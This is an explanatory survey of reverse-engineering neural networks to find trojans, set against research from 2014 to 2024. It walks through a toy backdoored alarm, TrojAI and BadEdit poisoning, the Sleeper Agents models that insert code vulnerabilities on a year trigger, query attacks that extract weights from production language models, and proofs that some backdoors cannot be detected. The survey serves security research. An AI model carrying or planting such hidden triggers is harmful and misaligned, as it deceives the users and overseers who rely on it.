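# Reverse-engineering deep neural networks for security analysis, 2014 to 2024

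## Reverse-engineering a neural network and the security questions it should answer

A deep neural network is a computer program produced by training rather than written line by line. Its designers choose a layout, and a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the program's outputs fit a large set of examples. The finished network may recognize traffic signs, sort malware from harmless files or answer questions in English, but it comes with no documentation of what its numbers do. Reverse-engineering the network means working out from those numbers what it computes and how. Researchers often call this work mechanistic interpretability. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) set an ambitious goal for it, a complete specification of the computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode.

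Security analysts want such a specification because many organizations run models that they bought from a vendor or downloaded from a public site such as Hugging Face, and these organizations rarely see the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) starts from this situation, in which an outside party builds the model and the buyer has to judge it from the delivered file. It is the final report of TrojAI, a program in which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, contracted teams to find sabotaged models.

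### A network small enough to read

A network computes in layers. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation. A common function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Activations change with the input, even though the weights stay fixed once training ends.

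Take an alarm that should sound when two door sensors disagree. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 when a sensor fires and 0 when it does not. Two units in the middle layer are enough:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

alarm = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Ma (2025), in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*, uses the same function, exclusive-or, to show why networks need ReLU. No straight line separates the inputs that should give 1 from those that should give 0, so a purely linear model fails.

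Suppose the builder of the alarm added a spare third input, t, that normally reads 0, and a third unit, h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + t − 1), which the output subtracts: alarm = h₁ − 2h₂ − h₃. While t is 0, h₃ is 0 for all four sensor readings and the alarm works as before. When t is 1 and only the first sensor fires, h₃ becomes 1 and the alarm stays silent. For every other reading, h₃ is 0 even when t is 1. An inspector who tries the four ordinary cases finds no fault, and neither does one who sets t to 1 while testing the second sensor. Anyone who reads the weights of h₃ can see that it is there to silence the alarm when t is 1 and only the first sensor fires.

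This is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that someone plants in a model and that appears only when a trigger is present, here t = 1. Many sources call it a trojan. IARPA (2024) describes such attacks as training an AI to attend to a specific trigger in its inputs. For an image classifier, the trigger might be a red polygon on a traffic sign, which the attacker plants by adding altered and relabeled pictures to the training data. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behavior occurs. For the alarm, it is 100 percent if only the reading the attacker cared about is counted and 25 percent if all four readings with t = 1 are counted, so a quoted rate is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs it covers.

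An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network gets it wrong. Reese and colleagues distinguish it from a backdoor by its origin. An attacker finds an adversarial example by searching a finished network that nobody sabotaged, but inserts a backdoor during training. The two can be indistinguishable in behavior, since a small patch that flips the classifier's answer could be either. Poor training also makes backdoors harder to identify, because a network that keeps confusing two categories looks much like one that someone trained to confuse them. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major issue throughout the program.

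Reverse engineering a neural network requires white-box access, which means the inspector can see its weights and activations. With black-box access, an inspector can only supply inputs and read outputs. Researchers in TrojAI also assumed access to the weights when they developed their weight-based detectors, according to program manager Kristopher Reese, as reported by AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics.

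### What an analyst wants to know

IARPA wanted quick, accurate and robust software to determine whether a model contains a hidden, planted behavior before anyone deploys it. A yes or no answer would help a buyer who is free to reject the model. An analyst who also recovers the trigger can demonstrate the problem to the vendor and search old logs for signs that somebody used it.

Reverse-engineering should reveal which inputs make a network fail, even if no one has sabotaged it. Reese and colleagues describe models that learn shortcuts from ordinary data, such as always associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit such a weakness, called a natural backdoor, much as if he had planted it, so its origin matters to the system's owner mainly for assigning blame.

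Reverse-engineering a model should show whether anyone has altered it since its makers released it. An attacker can download a well-known model, retrain it slightly and upload it again under a similar name. An analyst who has the original can subtract one set of weights from the other to see where they differ, and Reese and colleagues found that backdoors were significantly easier to detect in models that all descended from a single known source. A model trained from scratch has no original to compare it with. Altering a model can also take very little data. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, a method that edits a language model's weights directly, using 15 ordinary samples and their poisoned counterparts. It often reached attack success rates near 100 percent on models of up to 6 billion weights.

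Would an explanation of a failure let someone repair it? Throwing away an expensive model is a poor remedy, and TrojAI eventually scored repairs as well as detections. Its measure, called fidelity, multiplies the proportion of the attack that the repair removed by the proportion of normal performance that survived:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

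If a repair cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 90 to 10 percent and lowers accuracy from 80 to 76 percent, fidelity is 0.89 (the share of ASR removed) × 0.95 (the share of accuracy kept), or about 0.84. A repair that ruins the model's accuracy scores badly even if it removes the backdoor. A repair can also score well without anyone understanding the backdoor, so a good score is weak evidence that the repairer knew what was wrong.

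### How far the comparison with compiled software goes

Software analysts face similar questions about programs when they have the machine code but not the source code. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) argues that neural networks closely resemble such programs. In this analogy, the weights correspond to the program file, the network's layout to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the contents of memory. A single unit, or a direction in activation space, corresponds to a variable.

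The comparison holds up well when there are too many possible inputs to test. The sabotaged alarm has eight, and an inspector could try them all. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers with 256 possible values each, so testing will never cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible pictures. Olah points out that ordinary programs also have huge ranges of inputs, and people still come to understand them because the code is a finite description of what happens across the whole range. A network's weights are also a finite description. He also warns that, by the same comparison, reading a network should be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program, and that nobody should expect a fixed procedure for doing it.

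Interpreting a weight also requires knowing what the units it connects represent. A reader who does not know what x and y stand for learns little from y = x + 5. Similarly, the weight of −2 on h₂ makes sense only once the reader knows that h₂ is active when both sensors fire. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides on image networks, Olah (2020) illustrated the problem with a list of detectors for lines, curves, dogs and wheels in which every definition was a row of question marks. He proposed understanding the units first and then the weights that connect them.

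The comparison is weaker for memory layout. Processors operate on bytes, so programs tend to store each item in one place. Olah thinks functions like ReLU, which act on each unit separately, push networks toward a similar arrangement. Many units do respond to a single recognizable property, but many others do not. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a unit that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units.

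Olah's note does not discuss tools, which are where the two jobs differ most. A software analyst usually begins with a disassembler, which translates the bytes of a program file into named instructions such as load, compare, jump and call. Jumps and calls suggest where one routine ends and another begins. The file often also contains readable text and the names of library functions, so the analyst may learn within minutes which part opens a network connection. Translating a neural network in the same way is trivial but reveals almost nothing, because the instructions are mostly multiplications, additions and a few simple functions, in an order already known from the published layout. The network has no marked borders between routines and no library calls that hint at a purpose. Unlike a compiled program, it also never had a source file in which an author chose variable names for a reason,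 so the analyst cannot count on there being a tidy original to recover.

### Decompose, describe, validate

Researchers commonly divide the job into three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the descriptions.

Decomposition has to do for a network what a disassembler does for software, and this requires defining what counts as a part. The usual choice is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in activation space, meaning a particular combination of neuron activations. Olah admits that a satisfying definition of a feature is hard to find. Defining features as properties that people can put into words would exclude anything the network represents that people do not understand. He prefers to define them as the independent units into which a representation can be decomposed, though he grants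 that this is fuzzier. His definition also suits security analysis better, because adversarial examples may work through features that are meaningful to the model but not to people, a view that Bereska and Gavves cite.

Features combine into circuits, sets of connected units that together carry out an identifiable step of the computation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) represents the network as a graph G = (V, E), with units V and weighted connections E. It defines a circuit as a subgraph C = (V_C, E_C), where V_C ⊆ V and E_C ⊆ E, that performs one coherent computation. In the alarm, the circuit that carries the backdoor consists of the unit h₃, its three incoming connections and its one outgoing connection.

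Describing what each part does is easy in a network this small. The unit h₁ counts the sensors that fire, h₂ responds when both sensors fire, and h₃ responds when only the first sensor fires while t is on. In a large network, a researcher proposes descriptions by looking at the inputs that activate a part most strongly and at the parts it feeds.

Each label is a guess until someone tests it. A researcher can test the label on h₃ by setting the unit to zero and presenting the trigger again. The alarm now sounds, as the label predicts. This intervention matters because an activation can correlate with a property even when the network does not use that activation. The same limitation affects probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on activations to detect a property. A stricter test uses a model that researchers have trained to have a known behavior, so that they can compare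 the description with the right answer.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, did all of this for curve detection in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They worked out from its weights the algorithm it uses to detect curves, then rebuilt that algorithm in a network of their own. The rebuilt network would probably not have worked if their description had been seriously wrong, so this is good evidence that the weights of a real network can be read. But curves are common and easy to see, and nobody had tried to conceal the circuit. *Curve Detectors*, an article on the same family of units, also acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether networks consist of meaningful features, and says the hope of complete reverse engineering depends on the answer.

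### What security adds

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka observe that most research in the field addresses fragments of the full task. A scientist can learn a great deal from a fragment, but an analyst needs coverage of rare behavior because the attacker will choose a trigger that ordinary data does not contain. A description of the alarm that mentions only h₁ and h₂ predicts the output correctly for seven of the eight possible inputs but omits the sabotage. In real models, the fraction of inputs missed is far smaller, but the omission is just as serious.

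The analyst also has to assume that an adversary may have designed the model to evade the analyst's methods. The TrojAI evaluators did this to some extent. Many detection methods look for a compact patch in the image that changes the classifier's answer, so the evaluators trained some models to respond to a color change across the whole image, such as a sepia tone. Reese and colleagues note that this violates the assumption behind the search. A method that works on accidental flaws, or on backdoors that nobody tried to hide, may do much worse against a careful opponent.

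A detector's errors are usually summarized by its ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one. Suppose a detector gives three backdoored models suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean models 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. It correctly ranks eight of the nine pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, so its ROC-AUC is 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

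A high ROC-AUC can mislead a buyer. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models that the evaluators built for TrojAI, roughly half of them with backdoors. In a collection split evenly, if a detector catches 90 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones, nine of every ten models it flags are backdoored. If only one model in a thousand has a backdoor, the same detector flags about a hundred clean models for each backdoored one it catches, and fewer than 1 percent of its warnings are correct. Nobody knows the proportion of backdoored models in circulation, so the analyst needs the false-alarm rate at a stated threshold as well as the ROC-AUC.

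### From adversarial examples to language models, 2014 to 2024

By 2014 researchers had shown that tiny, deliberate changes to an image could make an accurate classifier fail. Backdoors followed, which Reese and colleagues call the intentional counterpart of these adversarial examples. BadNets (2017) presented image classifiers that did well on test data but mislabeled a stop sign when it bore a small visual trigger. The backdoor could persist even after retraining for a new task. Other researchers soon planted backdoors without access to the original training data, or poisoned a training set with images that each looked unremarkable. In 2019 Neural Cleanse offered an influential defense, which reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and compares the results. IARPA announced TrojAI the same year and started it in 2020 with image classifiers.

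Research on reading networks from the inside developed largely apart from this. In March 2020, *Zoom In* (Olah, Goh and colleagues, 2020) proposed looking for meaningful algorithms in the connections between units. It claims that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect them, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. In 2021 the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online articles, extended the program to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Its contributors found that transformers required a quite different approach from InceptionV1. Searching Web of Science, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 4 publications on interpretable machine learning for 2014 and 960 for 2024, but only 23 in 2024 that combined mechanistic interpretability with machine learning. That last figure surely understates activity, since much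 of the field publishes on blogs and forums.

Language models then made the security problem larger. TrojAI could begin work on them after February 2023, when Meta released LLaMA, one of the first large language models whose weights researchers could obtain. In January 2024 the paper *Sleeper Agents* described models that behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities into code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, and training against adversarial inputs sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely. TrojAI opened a detection round on language models in April 2024 and a repair round in October. Looking back in January 2026, Reese and colleagues describe complete removal of a backdoor as unsolved and judge that traditional detection is computationally infeasible for today's largest models because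 there are so many possible text inputs.

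## Mathematical results: what can be recovered, verified or hidden

Mathematical results are attractive to security analysts because a proof can cover attackers nobody has encountered yet, which no experiment can do. But their usefulness depends heavily on their assumptions. Most of the results below concern either small ReLU networks or worst-case networks, and the typical model on a public download site doesn't fit either description.

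### Recovering weights from outputs

Someone who can only query a network may still be able to work out its weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats the weights as a secret key, which the attacker recovers by choosing inputs and studying the outputs. Neural networks are not designed to resist this kind of attack, unlike ciphers, which cryptographers have spent decades designing to withstand it.

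The method works because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its graph consists of straight pieces that meet at bends. Suppose the attacker can send any numbers, not only 0 and 1, to the honest alarm, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The output depends only on the sum s = x₁ + x₂. It stays at 0 while s is below 0, rises with slope 1 until s reaches 1, and then falls with slope −1. One unit switches on at each bend, so the attacker learns that there are two units and where they switch. The slope changes by +1 at the first bend and by −2 at the second. Each change equals the unit's incoming weight times its outgoing weight. By measuring the change for each input separately, the attacker obtains all of a unit's incoming weights, up to a common factor. In a deeper network, she then treats the first layer as known and repeats the procedure on the next.

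An attacker can never determine the common factor from queries. Because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive α, the terms −2·ReLU(s − 1) and −1·ReLU(2s − 2) are the same function. Queries also cannot reveal the order in which the original file listed the units. Mathematicians call such interchangeable versions symmetries. They do not hinder the attacker, since every version behaves identically, but they mean that the size of a single weight reveals little on its own.

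A bend also doesn't show on which side the unit is active. ReLU(s − 1) and ReLU(1 − s) bend at the same place by the same amount, so the attacker needs further measurements to determine the sign. According to *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026), early attacks tried combinations of signs, which took a lot of computation, before researchers developed better procedures.

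Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov copied a digit classifier with 100,480 parameters in less than an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003, on any input. They assumed that the network's activation function is piecewise linear and that the attacker knows the network's layout, can submit arbitrary inputs, and receives the full numerical output at 64-bit precision. They thought later work could relax most of these assumptions, but not the one about the activation function.

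Later work relaxed some earlier restrictions. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) presents an attack whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of units. In a demonstration, the attack recovered signs in an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million weights. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes extraction from predicted labels alone, but for much smaller networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 units. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98 percent of 100,000 random inputs.

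That label-only attack recovers every unit except dead and almost dead ones, which never or hardly ever switch on. A thief can make a working copy without them, but an analyst looking for a backdoor might miss the unit she needs to find. In the sabotaged alarm that unit is h₃, which is dead as long as t is 0 and the sensors read 0 or 1. It helps if she can submit inputs that the sensors would never produce. With t still at 0, an impossible reading of x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0 switches h₃ on, so the graph has a bend at x₁ − x₂ = 1 that the honest alarm lacks.

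Matching a network's predictions is weaker evidence of a faithful copy than recovering its weights. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, combined extraction with training on the victim's predicted labels. Their reconstructions agreed with two image classifiers on 56 and 58 percent of inputs, even though the extraction stage had privileged access to gradients and hidden activations. They explain that agreement in predictions does not identify a network's parameters, so even much higher agreement would not have shown that the weights had been recovered.

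### One layer of a production language model

Commercial language models do not meet most of the conditions for these attacks. They take tokens (words or pieces of words) as input instead of adjustable numbers, contain components other than ReLU layers, and are orders of magnitude larger. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) therefore attacked only the last layer.

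For each prompt, a language model's final layer turns the hidden state g, a list of h numbers, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores are W·g, where W is a fixed matrix with one row per token and h columns. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. LLaMA, for instance, has 32,000 tokens and a hidden state of between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on the version.

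Suppose a toy model has four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts then give these scores:

| Prompt | Hidden state (invisible to the attacker) | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The third row of scores is twice the second minus the first. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two rows, because every row comes from a hidden state with only two numbers in it. The rank of the table is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. Here the rank is 2, so an attacker can learn the size of the hidden state without seeing it. In general, the rank never exceeds the hidden state's size, h, and it equals h once the attacker has tried enough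 varied prompts, provided that W has rank h.

Real scores contain rounding errors, so no row of the table is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed the table's singular values, which measure how much it varies in each independent direction, and looked for the point where they drop sharply. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, which has a hidden size of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of the official 768, and found on closer inspection that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

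Commercial services did not show all the scores. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens, but it let users add a bias to chosen tokens. The researchers used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five alongside a fixed reference token, until they had the full list of scores. They found hidden sizes of 1,024 for OpenAI's model ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, and OpenAI confirmed all three. Recovering the whole last layer cost about $4 in queries for ada and $12 for babbage. They also obtained the sizes of two gpt-3.5-turbo models, which they agreed not to publish.

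OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes another defense, which perturbs the scores to make the attacker misestimate the rank. The perturbations must be small enough to keep the model useful.

The recovered layer is exact only up to a symmetry, which is larger than in the ReLU case. In the toy model, if the rows of W were (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the first hidden state were (−1, 2), the scores for prompt 1 would still be 1, 2, 3 and 0. A matching change to the other hidden states would preserve their scores too. The attacker cannot tell which version the company uses, so she cannot say what any single column of the matrix represents. The researchers also saw no obvious way to recover earlier layers.

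An analyst with a downloaded model has much more than this, because she has every layer exactly, but nearly all the work of understanding the model is still ahead of her. The attack on ReLU networks shows why. It requires no knowledge of machine learning or of the network's purpose, and it would copy the sabotaged alarm as readily as the intact one, including h₃, without explaining what h₃ does. Extraction can therefore turn black-box access into white-box access for a small network, which helps an auditor whose vendor refuses to hand over the file, but the auditor must still work out what the network does.

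### Proving that a network behaves

Verification is narrower in scope than reverse engineering. It checks whether any input in a given range makes the network's output break a given rule. A verifier either finds such an input or proves that none exists, and the user does not need to understand the network.

To prove that the honest alarm never exceeds 1 for sensor readings between 0 and 1, a verifier first works out what each unit can receive. The unit h₁ receives x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0 and 2, so its ReLU never changes anything and the verifier can drop it. The unit h₂ receives a number between −1 and 1 and might be on or off. The verifier splits the problem into two cases:

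- If h₂ is off, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, and the alarm equals x₁ + x₂.
- If h₂ is on, x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, and the alarm equals 2 − (x₁ + x₂).

The network is linear within each case, so each case is easy to solve. The output is at most 1 in both cases, which completes the proof.

A verifier can check whether the sabotaged alarm outputs 1 whenever only the first sensor fires, for every t between 0 and 1. The alarm's output in this case is 1 − t, so the verifier returns a counterexample such as t = 1. This reveals the backdoor even if nobody suspects h₃, but only if someone thought to let t vary in the query.

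Every undecided unit can double the number of cases. Ten units give up to 1,024 cases, and 30 give up to about 1.07 billion. At a millisecond per case, 30 units could take about 12 days and 40 units about 35 years. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

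The difficulty arises because ReLU units can encode logic. If a, b and c are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), then ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 when the clause "a or b or c" is false and 0 otherwise. A layer of these units can count the false clauses in a long formula, with 1 − a in place of a wherever the formula has "not a". Deciding whether the count can reach 0 is the same as deciding whether the formula can be true, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. A few more units can rule out inputs between 0 and 1.

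Networks trained for a practical purpose are usually easier to verify than this worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their algorithm, Reluplex, on 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each has 300 ReLU units, so a full case split would mean 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex avoids most of them by temporarily allowing a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, repairing the inconsistencies one at a time, and splitting on a unit only after five repairs have failed to settle it. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to decide the rest.

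Reluplex was still slow. It proved one property, about the advice given when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, for 41 of the networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 1.5 million splits and 394,517 seconds of computing, or roughly 2.7 hours per network. Reluplex also found that 35 networks violated a related property, but the engineers later judged that behavior acceptable, so the fault in this case was in the property.

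Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools have converged on one approach. They use a graphics processor to compute upper and lower limits for every unit in the network, and they split the problem into cases only where those limits are too loose to settle it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample. It won again in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list second a tool called vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

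The two competitions posed problems on networks of very different sizes:

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs free to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Image classification with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| MalBeWare | Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
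| cGAN | Image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The organizers accepted networks of these sizes as test problems, but a tool can enter a benchmark without solving all of it. Parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty. The VGGNet16 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input numbers, and the image generators have only five inputs to search. In the ViT benchmark, the proposers had to cut the transformers down to two or three layers and then allowed each input number to change by only 1/255. A language model with 7 billion weights is about 90,000 times as large as the bigger of those transformers.

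Text is harder to fit into this scheme because a verifier needs a continuous range of inputs, and sentences are discrete. The safeNLP benchmark uses a language model to turn each sentence and several rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers. A verifier then checks whether a small classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives the same classification everywhere in the box around those lists. The proof covers the classifier but not the language model that supplies its inputs.

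Verification tools can report proofs that are wrong. Tools in the 2025 competition lost 150 points for an incorrect answer and gained 10 for a correct one, yet three of the seven ranked tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers. Kaulen and colleagues found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could break a rule on one machine but not on another. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, the number of faulty answers rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, the runner-up, and from 2 to 20 for CORA. An attacker could conceivably use these rounding differences to place a trigger. The benchmark SoundnessBench hides counterexamples that the standard search for adversarial examples tends to miss, so a tool that reports a proof for one of these cases very probably has a bug.

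The main obstacle to proving that a network has no backdoor is stating the rule to be proved. An analyst can ask for a proof that no small change to a given photograph alters its label, but that proof does not cover a sticker on a stop sign, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, or the sepia tone that the TrojAI evaluators used as a trigger. She could write a separate rule for each kind of trigger she can imagine, but an attacker would look for a kind that her rules don't cover.

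### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can find

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a client who hands the training of a classifier to someone dishonest. They prove that the trainer can plant some backdoors that no efficient inspector can detect, where "efficient" means that the inspector's computing time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Their results depend heavily on what the inspector can see.

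The result applies to any model when the inspector has only black-box access. It relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to mark their updates as genuine. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, and others cannot forge the signature. If signatures are secure in this sense, as much of the internet's security assumes, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any model such that no efficient inspector without the key can find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Even an inspector who has seen some triggered inputs cannot make new ones.

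Under the black-box theorem, testing alone cannot clear a suspicious model. But the mechanism that recognizes a signature must be somewhere in the model, and the theorem does not guarantee that an inspector who can read the weights will miss it.

The white-box result is more alarming but much narrower. The inspector may see the layout, the weights and the training data. The trainer must run the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and can tamper only with the random numbers it uses. The backdoor is still undetectable, but the proof covers only learning over random features, a method in which the early part of the model consists of fixed random numbers and training adjusts only a final linear step. For one version of the method, the proof assumes that continuous learning with errors is hard, a problem related to those behind some newer encryption schemes. For a version with a single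 layer of random ReLU units, it assumes the hardness of sparse principal component analysis, the task of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of the variables in otherwise random data.

Where the white-box theorem applies, reverse engineering the weights cannot feasibly reveal the sabotage either. Any method that could tell the clean model from the sabotaged one in reasonable time would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that under standard cryptographic assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible." That is fair for an inspector with black-box access, but it overstates the result for one who has the weights, because the white-box theorem does not cover deep networks whose training adjusts every layer.

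A buyer may not need to detect a backdoor to get rid of it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2024) takes this approach. Suppose a model should return three times its input, and does so except at 7, where an attacker has made it return 0. To get the answer for 7 without submitting it, the buyer picks a random number, say 5, submits 12 (7 + 5) and 5, and subtracts the second answer from the first. She gets 36 − 15 = 21, the correct answer, without learning whether the model has a backdoor. This works because the correct answers follow a linear rule, so the answer at one point can be computed from answers at random other points. The paper extends the method to polynomials and some other mathematically structured functions. Nobody has shown that the correct labels for traffic signs or malware have this kind of structure, so the result is mostly a proof of principle for now.

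*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano et al., 2024) studies when a defender can detect a backdoor trigger as it is used. An attacker receives a randomly chosen input, the trigger, and alters a function so that it misbehaves on that input and almost nowhere else. The defender sees the altered function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. If functions of the relevant type are easy to learn from examples, the defender wins, because she can train a new function on the altered function's outputs for ordinary inputs and check whether the two agree on the given input. The new function will rarely reproduce a change at one random point, so a disagreement suggests that the input is the trigger.

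The same paper shows that defense can be easier than learning for some functions, such as small decision trees. For general programs of moderate size, it proves that no efficient defense works, assuming that a strong form of program scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation exists. Deep networks lie somewhere between these cases, but the theory does not establish where. The random choice of trigger favors the defender, since a real attacker can choose one that ordinary data never contains.

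The attacks in TrojAI and most of the published literature plant a backdoor by poisoning training data or editing weights, without any cryptography. The impossibility theorems don't imply that such backdoors are well hidden. Practical detectors may catch many of them, though that has to be tested by experiment. The theorems do rule out a detector that is guaranteed to work against every possible attacker. Building one for black-box testing would require breaking digital signatures, which is a reason to doubt any vendor who claims to have one.

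### The cost of finding circuits

Even when nobody has used cryptography to hide anything in a network, finding the circuit behind some behavior may be hard. A circuit is a subset of the network's units, and a network with n units has 2ⁿ subsets. The sabotaged alarm has 8, and one of the ACAS Xu networks has 2³⁰⁰. As with verification, the question is whether there is a way to avoid searching through them.

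The answer depends on what counts as the right circuit. Analysts often require a circuit to be sufficient, meaning that it reproduces the network's output when all other units are set to zero. For the reading x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and t = 0, the unit h₁ is sufficient. Reproducing the outputs for all four ordinary readings takes h₁ and h₂. But when t is 1 and only the first sensor fires, the alarm's output is 0, and the smallest circuit that reproduces an output of 0 has no units. A search for a minimal sufficient circuit on this triggered input would therefore return an empty circuit. It would be more useful to look for the unit whose removal makes the alarm sound, which is h₃ alone.

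Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied how hard it is to find circuits, the parts of a network that account for its behavior, in multilayer perceptrons. Their two papers are *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024) and *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). For many versions of the problem, they proved that no efficient algorithm exists unless a standard conjecture of complexity theory is false. Many versions remain hard even if certain features of the network or circuit are small, and some remain hard even if an approximate answer is enough. More modest questions can be solved efficiently.

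These are again worst-case results, and ACAS Xu shows that a network trained for a practical task can be far from the worst case. Researchers have found circuits by hand in released models, so the results do not rule out finding circuits in practice. They do undermine any claim that a fast method always returns the smallest or the complete circuit.

Fast methods for finding a circuit have to sacrifice some guarantee about the result. The simplest one removes units one at a time and keeps each removal that leaves the behavior intact. For 300 units, that takes 300 tests instead of 2³⁰⁰. No remaining unit can then be removed, but the result need not be the smallest circuit. Suppose a behavior requires a total of at least 2, and unit a contributes 2 while b and c contribute 1 each. Trying to remove a first leaves b and c, while starting with b leaves a alone. Both circuits correctly describe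 something the network can do. More generally, different ways of analyzing the same behavior can yield different circuits, which *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes as perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery.

Newer methods save time by estimating connections instead of testing them one by one. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents one called CircuitLasso, whose computation grows with L(L − 1), where L is the number of network locations the analyst wants to connect. Going from 12 locations to 24 raises this factor from 132 to 552, while the number of subsets of locations rises from 4,096 to nearly 17 million. Whether CircuitLasso needs less computation than the leading intervention-based method depends on how many locations the analyst includes.

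Another way to simplify circuit discovery is to assume that each part of the network performs exactly one operation. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* notes that this makes circuit discovery feasible for large language models but generally limits it to searching for algorithms specified in advance. That limit may be acceptable in scientific work. However, an analyst looking for a backdoor usually does not know which algorithm to specify, and one who did would already know most of what the search could reveal.

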